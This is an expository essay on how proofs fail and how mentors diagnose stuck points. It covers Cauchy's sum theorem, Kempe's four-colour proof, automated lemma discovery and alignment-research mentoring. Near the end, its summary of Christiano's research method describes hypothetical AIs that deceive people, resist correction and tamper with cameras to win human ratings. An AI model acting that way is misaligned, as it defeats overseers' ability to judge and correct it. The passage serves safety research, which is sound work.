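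He took the three-term formula and asked how many terms of the series are needed at each nearby point x + h to bring the remainder below a given tolerance. If these numbers have a maximum, using that many terms at every point completes Cauchy's proof, but if they grow without limit as h shrinks to 0, the proof fails.

Seidel pointed out that the number of terms needn't vary smoothly. It could be roughly 1/h at every other point and still be finite at h = 0. This answers the objection that the number would have to be infinite there, which would contradict the assumption that the series converges. The xⁿ example behaves this way, since the number of terms climbs past 23,025 as x approaches 1 and then drops to 1 at x = 1.

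Seidel proved that a convergent series of continuous functions must converge arbitrarily slowly near any jump in its sum. He left open whether this could also happen where the sum has no jump. It can, for example when the partial sums are xⁿ(1 − xⁿ). He also mentioned the ordinary series for eˣ, for which even a million terms leave an enormous error at x = 1,000,000. Although no fixed number of terms keeps the error small for every x, some fixed number does so for all points close to any given x, and Cauchy's proof uses only those nearby points.

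According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought it revolutionary of Seidel to see that "a proof can be respectable without being flawless". But uniform convergence also has a separate history. Karl Weierstrass was using the concept by 1841, and his lectures did much to make it a standard tool. He apparently never referred to Cauchy's theorem or to Seidel.

Werndl separates how somebody first thought of a definition from the reason for adopting it, and remarks that even a definition that a computer produced at random could have a good justification. On this reading, "proof-generated" refers to the reason, so uniform convergence is proof-generated because the proof needs it, whoever wrote it down first.

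### Whether Cauchy was wrong at all

Cauchy returned to the theorem in 1853 and now required that the sum of the terms from n up to any later n′ "always" (*toujours*) become infinitely small when n and n′ are infinitely large. He tested this condition on sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …, a close relative of Abel's series. When n is very large, the remainder at x = 1/n is about 0.6244. This isn't close to 0, so the series violates the condition and is not a counterexample to the new theorem.

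Historians have argued about that "always" ever since. On the usual account, Cauchy overlooked the difference between pointwise and uniform convergence in 1821 and corrected this in 1853. Enrico Giusti, for example, takes "always" to mean that one n works for every x. Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Cauchy's Infinitesimals, His Sum Theorem, and Foundational Paradigms*, object that Cauchy never writes anything of the form "for every ε there is an N that works for every x", but does write about infinitely small and infinitely large numbers. They also ask what "always" could add if x stands only for ordinary numbers, since the series already had to converge at all of those.

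Their alternative builds on Abraham Robinson's rigorous 1960s theory of infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. On this reading, "always" includes points infinitely close to the ordinary ones. In the example of xⁿ, if x = 1 − 1/n and n is infinitely large, then xⁿ is about 1/e, or 0.37. This is not infinitely small, so the series fails the condition at that point. Robinson showed that requiring a condition of this kind at all such points is equivalent to requiring uniform convergence.

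If Cauchy already had this in mind in 1821, his theorem was true as he meant it, and Abel's series was not a counterexample. *Cauchy sum theorem*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab, notes that most people now consider the theorem false, but adds "if indeed it was a mistake". It also reports that Lakatos himself came to blame the confusion on different conceptions of the continuum, that is, of which points make up the number line.

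The infinitesimal reading explains the 1853 text well, especially the choice of x = 1/n. The case for reading the 1821 text this way is weaker. Bascelli and colleagues observe that Cauchy's earlier statement about convergence lacks the word "always", and they leave open whether he changed his condition or only clarified it. Two centuries after the textbook appeared, one of them, Mikhail Katz, still found two rival approaches in the literature, and he examines both in *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021). A mentor can usually settle such a question by asking the student which x's "every x" includes.

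### Other reasons to adopt a definition

Werndl argues that mathematicians have at least three good reasons for adopting a definition besides its origin in a proof, although Lakatos sometimes wrote as though proof-generated concepts simply replace naive ones. In natural-world justification, the definition captures an informal idea that helps people describe or understand the natural world. In condition justification, it is equivalent, in some natural way, to a condition people already valued. In redundancy justification, it drops an unnecessary condition from a definition already in use.

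Her examples come from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that follow a fixed rule but can still look random. A Bernoulli system is mathematically equivalent to forever rolling a die with any number of sides and any fixed odds. This definition has a natural-world justification, because people already had the idea of a series of independent trials.

The earlier definition is awkward to use, though, because the state of a physical system doesn't usually look like an infinite list of die rolls. Donald Ornstein gave an equivalent definition that avoids such lists. It requires a way of dividing the system's possible states into cells so that the cells the system occupies at different times are independent, and the complete record of cells, past and future, in effect determines the state. Ornstein's version has a condition justification, meaning that it is justified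 by its equivalence to the earlier definition.

The definition of "Bernoulli" for systems that change continuously instead of in steps also has a redundancy justification. The obvious definition is that such a system is Bernoulli if observing it at regular intervals gives a Bernoulli system for every interval length. Ornstein proved that checking one length is enough, so he could shorten the definition.

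The proof-generated concept in this field is Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. In the 1950s mathematicians suspected that some pairs of systems passed the standard test for equivalence without being equivalent. Andrei Kolmogorov proved this in 1958 by introducing entropy, which Yakov Sinai soon put into its present form. It is the highest average amount of information a system produces per step, over all ways of dividing its states into cells.

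A fair coin produces 1 bit per toss and a fair six-sided die about 2.6 bits per roll. Equivalent systems have equal entropy, so the coin and the die are not equivalent, although the old test could not distinguish them. The definition takes the highest value over all divisions because the proof would not work with the entropy for just one natural-looking division.

Entropy also has a natural-world justification, because it captures the informal idea of the amount of information a system produces. It is the only proof-generated notion among the main notions of randomness that Werndl examined. She also claims that nearly every mathematical subject has several kinds of justification. She bases this mostly on her general knowledge of mathematics, but she finds kinds other than proof-generated even in two of the subjects that Lakatos used as examples.

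### When the proof works but the idea is gone

A definition can make a proof work and still have little to do with the idea that prompted the conjecture. Lakatos was not very worried by this, though he warned against pretending that a proof-generated definition captures an intuitive idea when it doesn't. Werndl finds the same mistake in discussions of Ornstein's definition, which some philosophers presented as an account of randomness on the grounds that the cells visited at different times are independent.

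She answers with a system in a cube. Each step stretches every horizontal layer to twice its width, cuts it in half and stacks the halves back into the same square. A record of whether a point is in the left or right half looks like a series of fair coin tosses, so the cells are independent. But the system is not Bernoulli, because a point's height never changes. Ornstein's other requirement rules it out, but that requirement is there to secure the equivalence with die rolling, and nobody had derived it from an informal idea of randomness.

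A pure mathematician may not mind losing the original idea if the theorem is interesting enough, but an alignment theorist usually started with a question about machines, which a theorem about something else won't answer.

Suppose a student conjectures that every agent that reliably passes some difficult test has a goal. The student can't prove this until they define "has a goal" to mean that the agent's actions maximise expected utility for some utility function. The proof then takes one line, because every action is tied for best under the utility function that gives 0 to every outcome. But by this definition, a delivery robot that never leaves the depot also has a goal. The student has learned nothing about goals, since the proof doesn't even use the assumption that the agent passes the test.

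For Werndl, a proof-generated definition has to serve a *valuable* conjecture. The conjecture here contains the word "goal", so redefining that word changes the conjecture, and the student has to ask whether the new one is worth proving. Werndl has no general account of what makes a conjecture valuable, so this remains a matter of judgement. Theorists face a milder form of the same decision when they change how a theorem measures error, as happened with natural latents, an attempt to describe the concepts that different minds share.

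Lakatos claimed that nothing of the naive concept survives in proof-generated theorems. Werndl calls this an exaggeration, because the idea of a solid with flat faces and straight edges still "shines through" in the later definitions of a polyhedron. A student can check whether the original idea survives in a new definition by listing, before starting the proof, a few cases that the word must cover and a few, such as the parked robot, that it must not.

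Uniform convergence describes one way a series can approach its sum, but it excludes Abel's sine series, whose partial sums converge at every x. Mathematicians sensibly kept the word "convergent" for the old idea and gave the stronger condition its own name. A theorist who needs a narrow notion of "goal" can also give it a separate name, so that readers notice when a theorem is not about goals in general.

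### Telling a proof-generated concept from monster-barring

When monster-barring, Delta also narrowed a term after each awkward case, but without using the proof. Werndl points out that someone who changes a definition this way still doesn't know whether the conjecture is true.

Imagine that a defender of Cauchy had answered Abel by declaring that series of sines and cosines are not proper series. This gets rid of Abel's example, but Cauchy's proof makes no mention of sines, so the defender cannot say which step the new rule repairs. The rule also sorts other cases badly. It still admits the series whose running totals are xⁿ, which is just as bad as Abel's. And it excludes

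sin x + ¼ sin 2x + ⅑ sin 3x + …,

whose remainder after n terms is below 1/n at every x, and whose sum is therefore continuous. Uniform convergence gets all three right, and a person could adopt it without having thought of more than one of them.

A student's new definition can be tested like a mentor's guess about a hidden assumption, by checking that some line of the proof uses it. It also helps to try the definition on examples that did not influence its wording. Cauchy's 1853 condition passes the first test because he used it at the step where the proof needs the remainders to be small at neighbouring points, though it might look suspicious because it came after a well-known counterexample and ruled it out.

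It doesn't matter much if the student first chose the condition only because it excluded the counterexample. The condition may later turn out to be what the proof needs, but the student has no theorem until somebody shows this. The one-line proof about goals would also pass the test, since it does depend on the student's definition, so the mentor still has to ask about the robot in the depot.

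## What can be inferred from a proof that will not go through

A mentor who tells a stuck student "you must be assuming something" is drawing a conclusion from the failure. In full, the argument is:

1. The next line does not follow from the stated assumptions, at least by any means the student has tried.
2. The student believes the line anyway.
3. So the belief rests on something the student has not stated.
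4. This unstated thing is an assumption, or a feature of one of the concepts, and not a technique that the student lacks.
5. The student can find it by asking what would make the line follow.

Seidel reasoned this way about Cauchy's theorem, but he already knew it had counterexamples. A student who is stuck without a counterexample may be trying to prove a claim that is true as stated. Mathematicians were in that position for 86 years with the four-colour conjecture.

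### Kempe's proof

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed, while colouring the counties of England, that four colours were enough to keep neighbouring counties different, and he asked whether the same was true of every map. (Counties that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours.) Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof in 1879. *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* (Sipka, 2002) goes through the proof case by case, and *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) follows what later mathematicians did with it.

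Kempe began by showing that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries, and so three borders, come together at every meeting point. Each border has two ends, so 3V = 2E. If Cₖ is the number of countries with k borders, Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 then becomes

4C₂ + 3C₃ + 2C₄ + C₅ − C₇ − 2C₈ − … = 12.

The total is positive, so some country has five borders or fewer.

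The rest of the proof is by induction. Suppose four colours are enough for every map with n countries, and take a map with n + 1. Set aside a country X with at most five neighbours and colour all the others. If X's neighbours use only three colours, X can have the fourth. Otherwise Kempe has to recolour some countries so that X's neighbours use only three.

Suppose X's four neighbours are, in order, A (red), B (blue), C (green) and D (yellow). A's red-green chain contains every country reachable from A through only red and green countries. Swapping red and green throughout the chain never gives two adjacent countries the same colour. If C is not in the chain, the swap turns A green and leaves red free for X. If C is in the chain, the chain and X form a ring with B on one side and D on the other. B's blue-yellow chain cannot cross this ring, so swapping its colours turns B yellow while D stays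 yellow, which leaves blue free for X. *5-Coloring Planar Graphs with a Color Class of Order at Most |V|/6* (2025) gives the principle behind this, that two chains with no colour in common cannot cross.

Theorem of the Day points out that with five neighbours and only four colours, one colour has to appear twice. Let the neighbours be A (red), B (blue), C (yellow), D (green) and E (blue). If A's red-yellow chain misses C, or its red-green chain misses D, swapping the colours in that chain frees red. If the chains reach both C and D, they form two rings. The red-yellow ring separates B from D, and the red-green ring separates E from C. Kempe therefore swapped blue and green in B's chain, and blue and yellow in E's chain. B turns green and E turns yellow, which frees blue.

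Each swap works by itself, but in 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which "either transposition prevents the other from being of any avail". The two rings both contain red, so they can cross, and a green country in B's chain can then border a yellow country in E's chain. Making both swaps turns both of these countries blue.

Nine countries are enough to produce the clash. Add P, Q and S to the six already named:

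| Country | Neighbours, besides X | Colour | Colour after both swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, E, P, Q | red | red |
| B | A, C, P, S | blue | green |
| C | B, D, S | yellow | yellow |
| D | C, E, S | green | green |
| E | A, D, Q, S | blue | yellow |
| P | A, B, Q, S | green | **blue** |
| Q | A, E, P, S | yellow | **blue** |
| S | B, C, D, E, P, Q | red | red |

A reaches C through Q and S, and reaches D through P and S, so no single swap frees red. B's blue-green chain contains only B and P, and E's blue-yellow chain contains only E and Q. Swapping the colours in both chains leaves P and Q both blue, although they are neighbours.

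Four colours are still enough for this map: yellow for X and S, red for A and C, blue for B, D and Q, and green for E and P. *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) makes the same point about Heawood's own map, which refuted Kempe's argument but not the conjecture. In Lakatos's terms, Heawood's map was a local counterexample. Setting aside C, which has only four neighbours, instead of X would also avoid the trouble here. But according to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020), Errera found a map of 17 countries in 1921 on which Kempe's proof still fails.

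Heawood also saw how much of the argument was sound. With five colours available, X has no free colour only if its five neighbours all have different colours. The argument for four neighbours then works on A, B, C and D, because a chain in A and C's colours can't cross a chain in B and D's, which are different colours. So five colours are enough for every map. Kempe's swaps are still used, for example in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), which gives a near-linear-time method for colouring maps with four colours.

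### Objections to the inference

Kempe's proof assumed, without stating it, that the two chains never touch. Asking what would make the double swap work reveals this assumption at once. But it is false for some maps, and adding it as a condition would give a theorem about only the maps where those chains don't touch, whereas Guthrie had asked about all maps.

The third step of the inference treats the student's belief as evidence, but the student sometimes has no good reason for it. Kempe presumably trusted the double swap because each swap works separately and a similar plan had worked for four neighbours. Sipka notes that Kempe's paper has 16 diagrams, mostly simple illustrations of terms, and that none shows the argument working on a nontrivial map. Students also sometimes believe a line mainly because the conclusion depends on it.

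A belief can have good grounds that nobody could write into a theorem. Mathematicians call a cluster of countries reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to it, if necessary after some of Kempe's swaps. Heinrich Heesch judged by eye whether a cluster was reducible, and Wilson reports that he was right at least 80 per cent of the time. He was probably drawing on the thousands of clusters he had studied. That experience is a decent reason to trust his guess, but it isn't an assumption that could be added to make a proof go through.

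The fourth step, which rules out a lack of technique, fails for the four-colour conjecture because mathematicians lacked a method for proving it. The conjecture needed no further condition, and nobody was confused about what a map or a colour was.

Kempe had shown that every map contains a country with two, three, four or five sides, and that all of these except the pentagon are reducible. In 1904 Paul Wernicke replaced the pentagon with two larger clusters, a pair of adjacent pentagons and a pentagon next to a hexagon. But *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) notes that Kempe's colour swaps cannot prove a pair of adjacent pentagons reducible. In 1913 George Birkhoff used swaps to prove that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. The six countries around it have 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend to the diamond directly, and swaps turn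 the other 15 into colourings that do.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976, using a computer. Aberdein (2005), in *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, describes their proof as similar in nature to Kempe's, with 1,482 reducible clusters in place of his four shapes.

Aberdein also discusses two proofs that get stuck in much the same way but need different treatment. Both concern constructive mathematics, which accepts a proof that something exists only if the proof shows how to find it. The first is a proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let r be √2 raised to the power √2. If r is rational, it is the example. If r is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. A constructivist objects that the proof doesn't show which case holds. A difficult proof that r is irrational fixes this without any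 new assumption.

The intermediate value theorem says that if a continuous function is below m at one point and above m at another, it equals m somewhere in between. The usual proof relies on the principle that for any two real numbers, either they are equal or one is larger. Constructivists reject that principle in general, so better technique won't repair this step for them, and they have to change the theorem.

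The fifth step has the opposite problem, because it always succeeds. If a student has proved P but cannot get to Q, the assumption "if P, then Q" will repair the proof. Every other repair implies this one, so it is the weakest possible, but it only restates the missing line. Euclid placed one triangle on top of another to prove that two triangles are equal if two sides and the angle between them are equal. Geometers long distrusted that move, and many modern systems take the result as an axiom. It is useful to know that geometry needs such an axiom, but adopting it gives doubters no reason to trust Euclid's move.

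### Duhem's problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a failed prediction never refutes a single hypothesis. Predictions also depend on other theories, instruments and background conditions, so a failure shows only that something in the set is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, supposed there was another planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they tried the same repair, but there was no planet to find, and the explanation came from Einstein's theory of gravity.

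A theorist with a counterexample is better off than a physicist, because the theorist can check it against the proof line by line. The nine-country map satisfies Kempe's formula, since four countries have five borders and four have four borders, and 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. Each swap is legal, and the colouring goes wrong only when both are made, which shows exactly which line fails.

There is still plenty of doubt about how to make the repair. Heawood kept the method and weakened the conclusion to five colours, while Wernicke and Birkhoff looked for something to replace the pentagon so that they could keep the original conclusion. With the intermediate value theorem, constructivists can either assume more about the function or conclude only that it gets as close to m as one likes. Even the counterexample to x² ≥ x leaves a choice between restricting x and weakening the conclusion to x² + ¼ ≥ x.

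All of these repairs handle the counterexample, so the choice between them depends on what the theorem is for. Heawood's theorem that five colours are enough for any planar map is correct, but it is little help to someone who has to colour maps with four inks.

### Six diagnoses and their tests

A proof can fail for at least six reasons, and a different test helps to identify each.

| Diagnosis | Test | Result that supports the diagnosis |
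|---|---|---|
| False conjecture | Try the smallest cases, search numerically, try to prove the negation | A clear case refutes the conjecture |
| Missing condition | Add the suspected condition, then drop it | The proof works with it, and a counterexample appears without it |
| Wrong definition | Apply the definition to awkward cases | People agree on the facts but not on whether the case counts |
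| Weak method | Ask whether the argument would also prove a known falsehood | It would, although the conjecture survives every attempt to refute it |
| Slip | Redo the line | The author repairs it without changing the claim or the method |
| Difficulty created by the formalism | Restate the problem in another formalism | The difficulty disappears |

Small cases are usually the easiest place to start. In *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, Martin and Pease (2013) found that 33% of the 174 comments in an online group's work on a problem were examples, compared with 24% that developed the final proof. But small cases can mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, then gives 1,681 = 41² at n = 40. Mathematicians had proved the four-colour conjecture for all maps with up to 25 countries by 1922, and up to 40 by 1968, without knowing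 whether it was true in general.

It also matters which claim one tests. The four-colour conjecture is true, so no search could have refuted it, but a search for maps on which Kempe's double swap fails could have exposed his mistake with a map of nine countries.

Trying to prove the negation can be informative even when the conjecture is true. In the 1960s Edward F. Moore looked for a map that needed five colours by building maps with no known reducible clusters. He never found such a map, but one he built had no reducible cluster with a surrounding ring of 11 countries or fewer, so any proof using Appel and Haken's approach had to include at least one cluster with a ring of at least 12.

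A sorting program illustrates the test for a missing condition. *Lemma Discovery for Induction* (Johansson, 2019) uses the program, which sorts a list by inserting each item into an already sorted list, to show how a stuck proof can suggest a lemma. The proof gets stuck at the claim that inserting an item into the program's own output leaves it sorted. This claim remains true for any sorted list, whether or not the program produced it. It can fail if the list is unsorted, since inserting 2 into [3, 1] gives [2, 3, 1].

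A proof can also stall because people haven't agreed on a definition. Martin and Pease describe Kepler's star polyhedron, whose faces can be seen as 12 five-pointed stars or as 60 triangles. With stars, V − E + F is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6, and with triangles it is 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, so a better proof won't settle whether the solid is a counterexample to Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2. That depends on what people decide to count as a face.

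The student who tried to prove x² + 1 ≥ x by way of x² ≥ x had a weak method, because it required a known falsehood. Checking a method against known falsehoods can still miss a bad argument, though. Maps on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, can need seven colours, so any proof that five are enough in the plane must fail on a torus. Kempe's methods pass this test, even though his double swap is wrong, because they use two facts about the plane that fail on a torus. The total in his formula is 12 in the plane but 0 on a torus, and a ring of countries separates the countries inside it from those outside in the plane but can go round the hole of a torus without separating anything.

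It is hard to tell a slip from a deeper fault until somebody tries to fix it. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) recounts that Appel and Haken's proof contained fairly minor errors, which they corrected in a 1989 book. Kempe also tried to repair his proof, but neither he nor his contemporaries succeeded.

One way to test whether a difficulty comes from the formalism is to translate the problem into an equivalent form and see whether the difficulty remains. Peter Tait supplied such a translation for the four-colour problem in 1880. If the four colours are labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, each border can be given the sum of the labels on its two sides, adding each digit separately and counting 1 + 1 as 0. Neighbouring countries have different labels, so no border gets 00, and the three borders at any meeting point get the three other labels. The problem is now to colour the borders with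 three colours. *A counterexample for the polar conjecture of Spencer-Brown* (2026) describes Kempe's difficulty in this version too, where two paths of alternating colours share a border and so cannot both be switched at once. The difficulty therefore did not come from Kempe's way of describing maps. Alignment theorists face the question of whether the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty with agents that trust their successors, comes from the formalism.

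### A program that chooses its own repairs

Computer scientists have automated part of this diagnosis. *Productive use of failure in inductive proof* (Ireland and Bundy, 1996) describes a theorem prover that uses its failed attempts to find missing lemmas and more general conjectures. Most provers of the time relied on a person to supply these.

Their prover uses induction. To prove a claim about all lists, it assumes the claim for one list and tries to prove it for that list with an extra item at the front. A method called rippling marks the differences between the two versions of the claim. It allows only rewriting steps that preserve the common part and move the differences to where they no longer prevent the prover from using the assumption. Because rippling specifies how the proof should go, the prover can check which condition for the next step was not met when a proof fails.

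Bundy (1999), in *The Automation of Proof by Mathematical Induction*, explains the method with a claim about rotating lists. One rotation moves the first item to the end, so three rotations of [a, b, c] give [a, b, c] again. The claim is that rotating any list as many times as it has items gives back the same list. Write @ for joining two lists. If the claim holds for a list t, and h is the extra item, one rotation leaves the prover with

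rotate(length(t), t @ [h]) = [h] @ t.

The assumption covers t by itself, but not t with h on the end. The prover has a rule for carrying out that rotation, but rippling blocks it because the assumption has no place for h. The repair is to generalise the conjecture by adding a second list, k:

rotate(length(l), l @ k) = k @ l.

For example, if l is [a, b] and k is [c], two rotations turn [a, b, c] into [c, a, b]. The original claim is the case where k is empty. The stronger claim is easier to prove by induction because the induction hypothesis now covers every k, including one that ends in h.

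If the prover knows nothing about joining lists, it soon gets stuck again, at (t @ k) @ [h]. This time it has no rule that matches, so it looks for a missing lemma. The stuck expression suggests the form

(X @ Y) @ Z = X @ F(Y, Z),

where F is unknown. While trying to prove this, the prover works out that F must also mean joining, which gives the lemma (X @ Y) @ Z = X @ (Y @ Z).

A mentor might have said "something is missing" in both cases. The program distinguishes the two failures because a rule matched but was blocked in one, and no rule matched in the other. Neither repair adds a condition to the theorem, so the fourth step of the mentor's inference would have been wrong both times.

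The method depends heavily on knowing what kind of proof to expect. *Productive use of failure* (1999), a project page from Heriot-Watt University, calls the analysis "rather static" because the program searches for patterns of failure that its designers fixed in advance. The method can also generalise too far and waste time trying to prove a false claim, so Johansson recommends combining generalisation with a search for counterexamples.

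*Adventures in Mathematical Reasoning* (2020) describes a program that detects when a proof attempt is diverging instead of getting closer to its goal. When a prover failed to show that reversing a list twice gives back the original, the program proposed the missing lemma, that reversing a list X with Y added at the end gives Y followed by the reverse of X. According to *A Divergence Critic for Inductive Proof*, the program failed mainly when several patterns of divergence overlapped or when it could not guess the right-hand side of a lemma.

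Later tests of guessing lemmas from stuck lines were disappointing. Johansson (2009), in a doctoral thesis, built a version for another prover and found few proofs on which it both applied and succeeded. A simpler technique, which generalises whatever remains after the prover has used its assumption, often worked well. Johansson's survey reports that a program that did not use failed attempts was slow, but found more of the lemmas needed for difficult proofs than the program that used the stuck line. It generated simple equations about the basic functions, discarded those with counterexamples and tried to prove the rest.

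## How a mentor reads the place where a mentee is stuck

A mentor can ask a mentee why they expected the next line of a proof to be true, while a theorem prover can use only the line where the mentee got stuck. To ask this, the mentor and mentee must first find the stuck point, the exact step at which someone cannot continue a proof or a formal definition. "I can't get the proof to work" is too vague to identify that step, but "I can't show that this sum is smaller than that one" is specific enough to discuss.

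Someone who finishes an argument has accepted every step in it, including any that depend on an unstated assumption. Abel, for example, knew that Cauchy's theorem had exceptions and still wrote a proof with the same gap. A mentee who is stuck has noticed that they believe more than they have written down. The mentor then knows where in the argument to ask what is missing, though not yet whether it is a condition, a definition or a technique.

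Mentors can take a long time to notice where a mentee is stuck. In the *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair recalls that the weekly group meetings were mostly check-ins, so nobody could follow everyone's project. Altair wishes the fellows had presented their work to each other a few weeks in. Altair also encourages fellows to write explainers of existing research, partly because writing one shows them where their own understanding ends. Wentworth noticed only late in his apprenticeship experiment that Aysajan lacked the skill of keeping a typical example in mind for each abstract idea. By then they had covered a good deal of technical material, and Wentworth now thinks the examples should have come first.

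### From a hunch to a conjecture

Wentworth's conjecture workshop is an exercise for someone who has an intuition but no precise claim to prove yet. In the version *MATS Models* describes, one person tries to turn an intuitive argument into a mathematical conjecture, and a second person, the facilitator, helps them articulate the idea. Some programmers explain their bugs to a rubber duck because they often find the mistake while explaining. The facilitator serves the same purpose but can also ask questions.

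The speaker and facilitator start with a concrete story. In Wentworth's example, someone wants ten people to come to a party on a particular night. If each person could do any of 20 things that evening, there are 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) combinations, and the host wants just one. Whenever the speaker says something abstract, the facilitator asks for a physical example.

The discussion then moves to a concrete claim about the story, that the host has to send all ten people the same time and place because the party won't work if half get different details. The facilitator keeps asking what each phrase corresponds to physically.

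The speaker then claims, in general terms, that a system that steers part of the world into a small set of states needs actions that consistently "point in the same direction". The facilitator has the speaker repeat this slowly several times, names each important thing in it, and asks what kind of thing each one is. A "direction" might be a single state, a set of states or a ranking of states. If the speaker can't say which, they have found a place where they are stuck before starting a proof.

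The fourth step is to write down the formal properties of these things and the claim about them. Wentworth's attempt uses a probability distribution P′ over the states of the world in which the party happens. An action's score is the expected value of log P′(X), where X is the resulting state, so an action scores well if it tends to lead to states that are likely under P′. The claim is that many of the host's actions must score in the top n per cent.

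Here the facilitator asks whether the story can vary in ways that the formal version can't, or vice versa. In the story, the party could start at seven or eight, as long as every guest gets the same time. A formal version that fixed the time at seven would be too narrow, and one that let each guest have a different time would lose the constraint the story depends on. If anything is still vague, the pair go back to the concrete story.

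Wentworth calls the last step wiggling, after a habit from school geometry. If a triangle is drawn inside a circle with the diameter as one side, the third corner can slide along the circle and its angle stays at 90 degrees, but the angle changes as soon as the corner leaves the circle. The speaker does the same with the conjecture, taking a typical example and moving every part that the mathematics leaves free. The facilitator asks whether the same parts can move in the original story, and leaves the speaker to answer.

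Wentworth's *How to Play a Support Role in Research Conversations* adds questions that work at any step. The facilitator can ask for two or three examples that are as different as possible, or for an anti-example, a case where the idea would not apply. In Wentworth's experience, "approximately 100% of people are not annoying enough" about asking for examples. The facilitator can also repeat the idea back and ask what is missing.

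There is little evidence that any of this works. Wentworth reports that people find the exercises valuable after doing them once, but says he has no idea how often they need repeating or whether the skills last.

### A definition with nothing to prove

Wentworth tried the workshop on a MATS cohort that met online four days a week for six weeks. One participant described the course in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. In the theory week, small groups looked for a formal definition of a "boundary", such as the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, with as few assumptions as possible. They then picked one group's definition, tried to make it more precise or find mistakes in it, and asked what would go wrong if someone relied on it heavily. None of them believed they had found the right definition, but the participant thought the exercise was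 useful and fun.

The conjecture workshop, three days later, went less well. The participant couldn't quickly think of a suitable conjecture, so they practised on a statement that didn't really make sense. Wentworth replied that this was the only workshop where his mistake went beyond allowing too little time. Many people in the cohort had formalised an intuitive concept but never asked what followed from it, so "they didn't have an actual claim". He thought he should have emphasised much more that a conjecture usually needs two sets of properties, those it assumes and those it derives from them.

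"An even number is a multiple of 2" is a definition, so it needs no proof. "The sum of two even numbers is even" assumes one property and derives another, so it can be true or false. A mentee who has only a definition may feel stuck on the mathematics, but a better technique won't help because they have no claim to prove yet. It helps more to ask what else should be true of anything that fits the definition.

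The cohort also discussed boxed AI, a system that tries to affect the world only through approved channels. One could conjecture that such a system never crosses a person's boundary, which would give the cohort a claim to try to refute. The claim may well be false, since a message sent through an approved channel can still do harm.

Wentworth did not say how many people had this problem, and he blamed his own instructions for it. Earlier groups, whom he had selected differently, had needed quite different help. His written steps include asking what the claim says formally, but someone can complete three of the five without separating what the claim assumes from what it concludes.

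Experienced theorists get stuck here too. ARC hopes to understand why a model usually does well, and use that to detect when it gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons. One of its researchers wrote in 2026 that this sounds sensible in English, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and the idea is mostly set aside for now. The same researcher admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", a word it uses constantly. But an undefined word is a smaller obstacle when people can test a claim before agreeing on the definition. ARC's work on mechanistic estimates has gone well, and has produced a method that beats random sampling on one simple type of neural network.

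### Proposals and the stories that break them

Wentworth's facilitator protects a half-formed idea, while Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* describes a more aggressive routine for more developed ideas. Christiano alternates between proposing a way to train a safe AI and telling a plausible story in which the resulting AI deliberately deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the proposal, even if the events in it are unlikely.

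Suppose an AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. In Christiano's story of failure, the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that tampers with the cameras, which gets the best rating because the videos look wonderful. The next proposal is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. This fails if the AI's model of the world contains facts about events off camera that the assistants cannot extract.

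A third proposal is to search only for models of the world that a person can understand. Christiano imagines that the search finds a model that describes only atoms and predicts the videos perfectly. Facts that connect atoms to things people care about would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out.

This last story turns out to be impossible as told, because the computer would have to simulate, atom by atom, a world that contains the computer. Christiano then finds that a milder version of the problem remains, in which the AI uses concepts that are simpler than human ones or just alien to people. The counterexample needed as much checking as the proposal, because a junior researcher might have abandoned the proposal at the first version of the story, or decided that it was safe once that version failed.

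Christiano tries different things depending on where he is stuck. If he can't think of a story of failure, he fills in more details of the proposal, which makes it easier to attack. If every proposal seems bound to fail, he fills in the stories of failure instead, to see whether they contradict themselves or something he knows about the world. When they contradict a fact that seems safe to rely on, he adds it as an explicit assumption and discards the stories that violate it. If the stories hold up but he can't find a new proposal, he tries to combine them into an argument that the whole task is impossible, which he would count as a kind of success. He put the chance of finding a proposal with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%.

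One reader objected that you can always tell a generic story in which the AI learns a rule that works in every situation people thought of, then fails in one they didn't. Christiano replied that he would start with that story but keep adding details, such as which rule and which situation, until it broke down or he was convinced that it could happen. He agreed that this takes discretion. The method is therefore hard for a beginner to use, because they haven't yet learned when to stop adding details.

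Mark Xu's *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* divides the same routine into smaller steps. The theorist works out what should happen in realistic cases, translates this into cases simple enough to do by hand, looks for a general rule that gives the right answers, and then looks for cases where the rule fails. This helps a mentor because people get stuck on different steps. Someone who can't say what should happen in a simple case probably has an unclear concept. Someone who knows the right answer in every case but can't find a rule may be treating one of the cases specially without noticing.

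Xu asks that second person how they knew what they wanted in this case, whether they would want the same in a slightly different one, and whether all the examples share a property that the rule depends on. It also helps to write the same situation in two equivalent ways. "A and B" means the same as "it is not true that A is false or B is false", so a rule that treats them differently must depend on the wording. Xu also distrusts the feeling that an idea is "intuitively broken" and recommends continuing until one can state exactly why it fails.

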